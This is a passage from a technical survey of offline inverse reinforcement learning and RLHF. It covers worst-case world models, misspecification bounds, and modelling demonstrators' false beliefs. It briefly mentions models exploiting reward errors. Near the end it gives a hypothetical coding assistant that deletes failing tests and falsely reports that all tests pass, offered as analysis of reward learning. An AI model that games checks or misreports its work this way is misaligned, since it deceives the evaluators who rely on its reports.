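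The weight can also be too large. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, ran RAMBO with five weights. On HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 produced similar value estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates became very negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. They trace the problem to the set M, which limits the model only on the dataset, so minimising over M can make values elsewhere arbitrarily low. RM-IRL also limits the model only on the dataset.

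The adversarial loss weights that Qiao and colleagues report may not be directly comparable with the 0.01 used in the IRL experiments. Wei and colleagues found that RAMBO's published code sums the adversarial loss over a batch of 256 samples when it should average it, so the stated weight of 0.0003 is effectively 0.0768. If Qiao and colleagues used that code unchanged, their 0.05 corresponds to 12.8 on the corrected scale.

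Worst-case training therefore removes the need to choose a measure of uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how much caution to apply, so it still needs the kind of tuning that Wei and colleagues object to in pessimistic penalties. In its favour, they used one weight for all nine settings, though they had to adjust the length of the simulated paths to the robot, using 5 steps for HalfCheetah and 40 for the others. Rigter and colleagues also tried choosing RAMBO's settings without access to the environment, by looking at how large and how stable the value estimates were during training. This lowered the total score by only about 5 per cent.

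Qiao and colleagues propose a more controllable form of pessimism. They train their model to predict next states about as bad as the worst state within a fixed distance of the recorded next state, and this distance sets the degree of caution. They report significantly better results than RAMBO. The same change could in principle be made to RM-IRL, which shares RAMBO's update.

### Later results and the CleanIL library

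The 2023 scores no longer reflect the best available methods. With known rewards, *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a new best result on the D4RL robot tasks in a comparison with 19 methods, including RAMBO. In imitation learning and IRL, later researchers have used offline ML-IRL as a baseline. It is one of six baselines in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024), which includes neither BM-IRL nor RM-IRL, and it also appears in *OLLIE* (2024).

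*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results than offline ML-IRL on versions of these tasks with random rewards and risk-averse demonstrators. It also notes that offline ML-IRL needs extra data from non-experts to train its world model. BM-IRL and RM-IRL also had such data in the 2023 benchmark, so a user with only ten demonstrations couldn't count on similar results.

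The software library that Wei presents in *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes RM-IRL but not BM-IRL. Of its seven algorithms, only RM-IRL and offline ML-IRL learn a world model. Wei also recommends a gradient penalty, which stops a network's output from changing too steeply. In 2023, Wei and colleagues suggested a similar constraint on the world model as a possible fix for BM-IRL's instability.

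The plans for the library include a stricter test of the learned rewards. Wei argues that a reward should be judged by whether it can train new policies from scratch, in the same environment and in different ones, as well as by the policy learned alongside it. The 2023 robot experiments evaluated only that policy. Zeng and colleagues had gone further with offline ML-IRL. They learned a reward using medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay data, and trained a new policy on the labeled data. That policy performed about as well as one learned directly. Both datasets came from the same simulated robot, so the experiment did not test whether the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

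## What the method offers for learning human preferences

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. One is to build a machine that performs a task well, in which case a wrong reward is harmless if it still produces good behaviour. The other is to learn what the demonstrator prefers, which requires the right reward. The robot experiments measured success at the first aim. Whether the 2023 method helps with the second depends largely on how it treats people who are mistaken.

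People often act on false beliefs. Studies in cognitive science have found that they underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over random events. Someone steering a robot arm by remote control might misjudge its inertia and keep overshooting a cup. Ordinary IRL would infer that they want to reach a spot behind the cup. A method that also infers beliefs could treat the overshoot as an error and help the person reach the cup.

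Wei and colleagues say that inferring a demonstrator's biased beliefs is desirable for studies in psychology and human-robot interaction, but they leave the search for priors suited to "sub-optimal and biased human demonstrators" to future work. They don't discuss aligning AI with human values, though Wei made that connection in a blog post on 27 May 2023, *Bayesian Theory of Mind for RLHF*, subtitled "Towards Richer Human Models for Alignment". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward to people's comparisons of a model's outputs and then trains the model to maximize that reward.

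### Wei on imitation, IRL and RLHF

In January 2024, Wei asked on the blog why language models need RLHF at all, and cross-posted a shorter version to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce good responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behaviour cloning applied to text, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

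A model trained this way sees only other people's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One mistake can produce text unlike anything it was trained on, which leads it to make more. In the worst case, an imitator with an error rate of ε accumulates errors in proportion to T²ε over T steps. If it practises on its own outputs and receives corrections, the total grows only in proportion to Tε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, that is roughly the difference between 100 errors and one. Wei notes that language models seldom go off course as completely as robots do and more often get stuck repeating phrases, though researchers disagree about why.

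Wei compares three methods on whether they can correct this problem and whether they can do better than the data they learn from:

| Method | Corrects errors on its own outputs? | Can outperform its data? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No |
| IRL | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |

IRL corrects the problem because it runs the learner and lowers the reward wherever the learner's behaviour departs from the expert's. RLHF also trains the model on its own outputs, but the reward comes from comparisons. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

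exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the choice rule from IRL with two options and no future steps to plan for. Training then maximises the fitted reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. RLHF can outperform training on demonstrations because people can often recognise a better response than they could write.

Wei doubts that it does so by much in practice, because it would need both an accurate reward and demonstrations with plenty of room for improvement. Wei considers the first very unlikely, because models learn to exploit errors in the reward, and the second uncertain, because companies put great effort into collecting good demonstrations. In results for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the version trained only by supervised fine-tuning earned rewards close to those of the RLHF versions. Much of the benefit of RLHF may therefore come from letting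 the model practise on its own outputs. This evidence is indirect, since the scores come from a learned reward, which Wei expects to be inaccurate.

If so, IRL could in principle replace supervised fine-tuning, and researchers had already tried this with a language model that could also backspace. The main obstacle is the computation needed to generate fresh samples from the model each time IRL updates the reward, whereas RLHF can train its reward once per session. Wei suggests that the repeated updates might also make IRL harder to exploit, since the reward can adjust to what the model has learned.

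This argument doesn't rely on the 2023 method. The argument assumes an expert who acts optimally in a known environment, so it doesn't account for false beliefs. In text generation, the dynamics are also trivial, because choosing a token adds it to the text. A writer's false beliefs concern facts about the world, and a world model over strings of tokens wouldn't represent them. The "No" for IRL in the last column also depends on the assumption of a well-informed expert. If a system could work out what a mistaken demonstrator wanted, it could plan with a more accurate model and do better than the demonstrator.

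### When the model of the person is wrong

To tell a wish from a mistake, an analyst needs a theory of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result shows that behaviour can't supply this theory. For every sensible account of a person, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against that desire. The cautious driver, for example, might want to crash but always choose the action least likely to cause a crash. Recordings from more roads wouldn't settle which account is right, because both predict the same driving on every road.

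If nothing is known about how a person plans, any policy a system chooses could be very bad. Some reward that fits the person's behaviour will make that policy fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. The reasonable account has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

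Wei and colleagues rule out the driver who wants to crash by assuming that demonstrators plan well given their beliefs. But the assumed model of the person may still be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that if the analyst's assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. At the time, they supposed that the optimal policies would still be similar if the error was small.

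Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that even this weaker guarantee fails. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Even a tiny error in the dynamics rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds for an error in the discount factor, which analysts often choose fairly arbitrarily.

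For example, suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B, and the analyst assumes that each has a probability of 0.5. Adding 1,000 to the reward for A and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for B leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so the behaviour fits both the original and the altered rewards. If the probability of A is really 0.51, the altered rewards overrate the action by 20. With a smaller error in the probability, it would take larger changes to the rewards to overrate the action by as much, but the behaviour fits equal and opposite changes of any size.

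The rewards in the 2023 method depend only on the state and action, so this exact trick isn't available, but the ambiguity Kang describes has the same effect. Adding a function Φ of the state leaves behaviour unchanged only if the analyst calculates its expected next value with the demonstrator's dynamics, and a large Φ magnifies any error in the analyst's model of them. Inferring the dynamics instead of assuming them doesn't remove the problem, since the inferred model will also contain some error. Worst-case training doesn't help either, because it guards against errors in the dynamics but takes the inferred reward as given.

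Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find a similar weakness when the error lies in the analyst's model of the demonstrator's policy. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The analyst still infers a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator's behaviour differs from what the analyst assumes only at the actions in the dataset.

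### When better models of people help

These results describe what an analyst can guarantee in the worst case, across all rewards that fit the data. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may avoid the extreme cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards could reduce the problem, provided the set still contains the true reward. The robot experiments do restrict rewards, to between −10 and 10, but these limits aren't based on knowledge of a demonstrator's preferences.

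Hong and colleagues consider their own counterexample contrived, and give a condition under which improving the model of the person reliably helps. They call it strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

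where the error in the model is the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Wei and colleagues also bound the effect of false beliefs about the dynamics. If Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next states, the error in the model of the person is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 80,000Δ, so even a difference of 0.001 would allow an error of 80. The bound therefore gives little practical assurance over long horizons.

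The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators in three grid worlds where moves go astray 30 per cent of the time, and made the demonstrators underestimate that risk. Small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found a similar result in the game Lunar Lander when simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate 10 human players. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this human policy.

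In each of these tests the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that only one reward fits best. Human preferences are much less constrained. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards by their parameters. A tiny reward and its negative are close by that measure, yet they lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

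The kind of mistake the model allows for also matters. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compare reward inference that uses the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes noisy but otherwise rational choice. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An analyst who assumes the person plans rationally concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one. Wei and colleagues' method cannot represent short-sightedness, so it would have to explain the same walk through the person's reward or a false belief about the dynamics.

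### Robustness and real beliefs

The 2023 method is robust because it assumes that the demonstrator understands the world well. To learn what people with mistaken beliefs want, it would have to drop that assumption wherever those beliefs are wrong.

Suppose the driver believes that late braking works only half the time, while recordings of other drivers show that it works 99 per cent of the time. A safe stop is worth 10, a crash is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The driver expects a discounted future value of 4.5 from late braking, while a world model learned under a strong accuracy prior predicts 8.91. To explain why the driver brakes early, the method has to make the reward for late braking 4.41 too low. The car would then treat the false belief as a dislike of late braking, and would keep braking early even after the driver had learned the truth. The robot experiments used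 a similar mix of data.

In situations the recordings don't cover, the world model differs from the driver's beliefs for another reason. Worst-case training can make it predict that late braking always ends in a crash, which the driver may not believe. Such a model may be useful for cautious planning, but a psychologist shouldn't treat it as a description of what the driver believes.

A weaker prior would leave more room for false beliefs, but it would also allow the false optimism seen in the grid experiment. This conflict arises because the same world model is used both to explain the demonstrator's choices and to train a policy for the real world. Two separate models could be used instead. One would represent the person's beliefs, with a prior based on known human errors such as underestimating inertia, and the other would represent the real environment and could be as pessimistic as safety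 requires. SERD, the earlier joint method, allows this separation, but its experiments didn't use it.

### Evidence from models of people's beliefs

Reddy and colleagues, whose work Wei and colleagues cite, do keep the two models apart. They assume the real dynamics are known or learned separately. They narrow down the person's beliefs by using several tasks with known rewards, because one set of beliefs must then explain the person's actions in all of them. They also try a prior under which the person can expect only outcomes that some available action could produce. This prior fits someone who mixes up the controls and excludes beliefs in impossible movements.

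Their system can then help a person without knowing their goal. When the person presses a control, the system uses the inferred beliefs to predict where they expect to go, then chooses the action whose real result is closest. In the Lunar Lander study, people played with and without this assistance, and Reddy and colleagues report that the inferred beliefs made it possible to help them.

The tasks with known rewards provide the sort of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. Such tasks are easy to set up in a game, where the experimenter can tell the player where to land, but few tasks involving broader human values have a true reward that anyone knows in advance. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which is less plausible for someone still learning.

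In RLHF, the relevant beliefs may be about the AI itself. In a separate 2025 paper, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues propose that people's comparisons depend on what they think the AI can do. For example, a person might compare two unfinished drives, one heading for a short route through a narrow gap and the other for a longer, wider road. Someone who trusts the car's steering may prefer the first, and someone who doesn't may prefer the second, although both want to arrive quickly and safely. Dandekar and colleagues add these beliefs to the model of preferences and bound the error in the final policy. They also ask which beliefs about the AI labellers should ideally hold.

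People can also be wrong about what an AI has already done. Suppose a coding assistant deletes the tests that its program fails and reports that all tests pass. An evaluator who believes the report will approve, and an ordinary reward model trained on that approval will learn to reward deleting tests. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can infer from the approval only that the evaluator likes programs that pass their tests.

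The reward can remain ambiguous even when the evaluator's beliefs are known perfectly. Let G be a list of the true values of the assistant's possible behaviours, and let each row of a matrix B give the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to those behaviours after seeing one report. If the evaluator judges each report by its expected value, the feedback depends only on BG, so adding any N with BN = 0 to G leaves the feedback unchanged. For example, if the evaluator never suspects that the assistant might delete tests, the column of B for that behaviour contains only zeros, and the feedback is consistent with any value for it.
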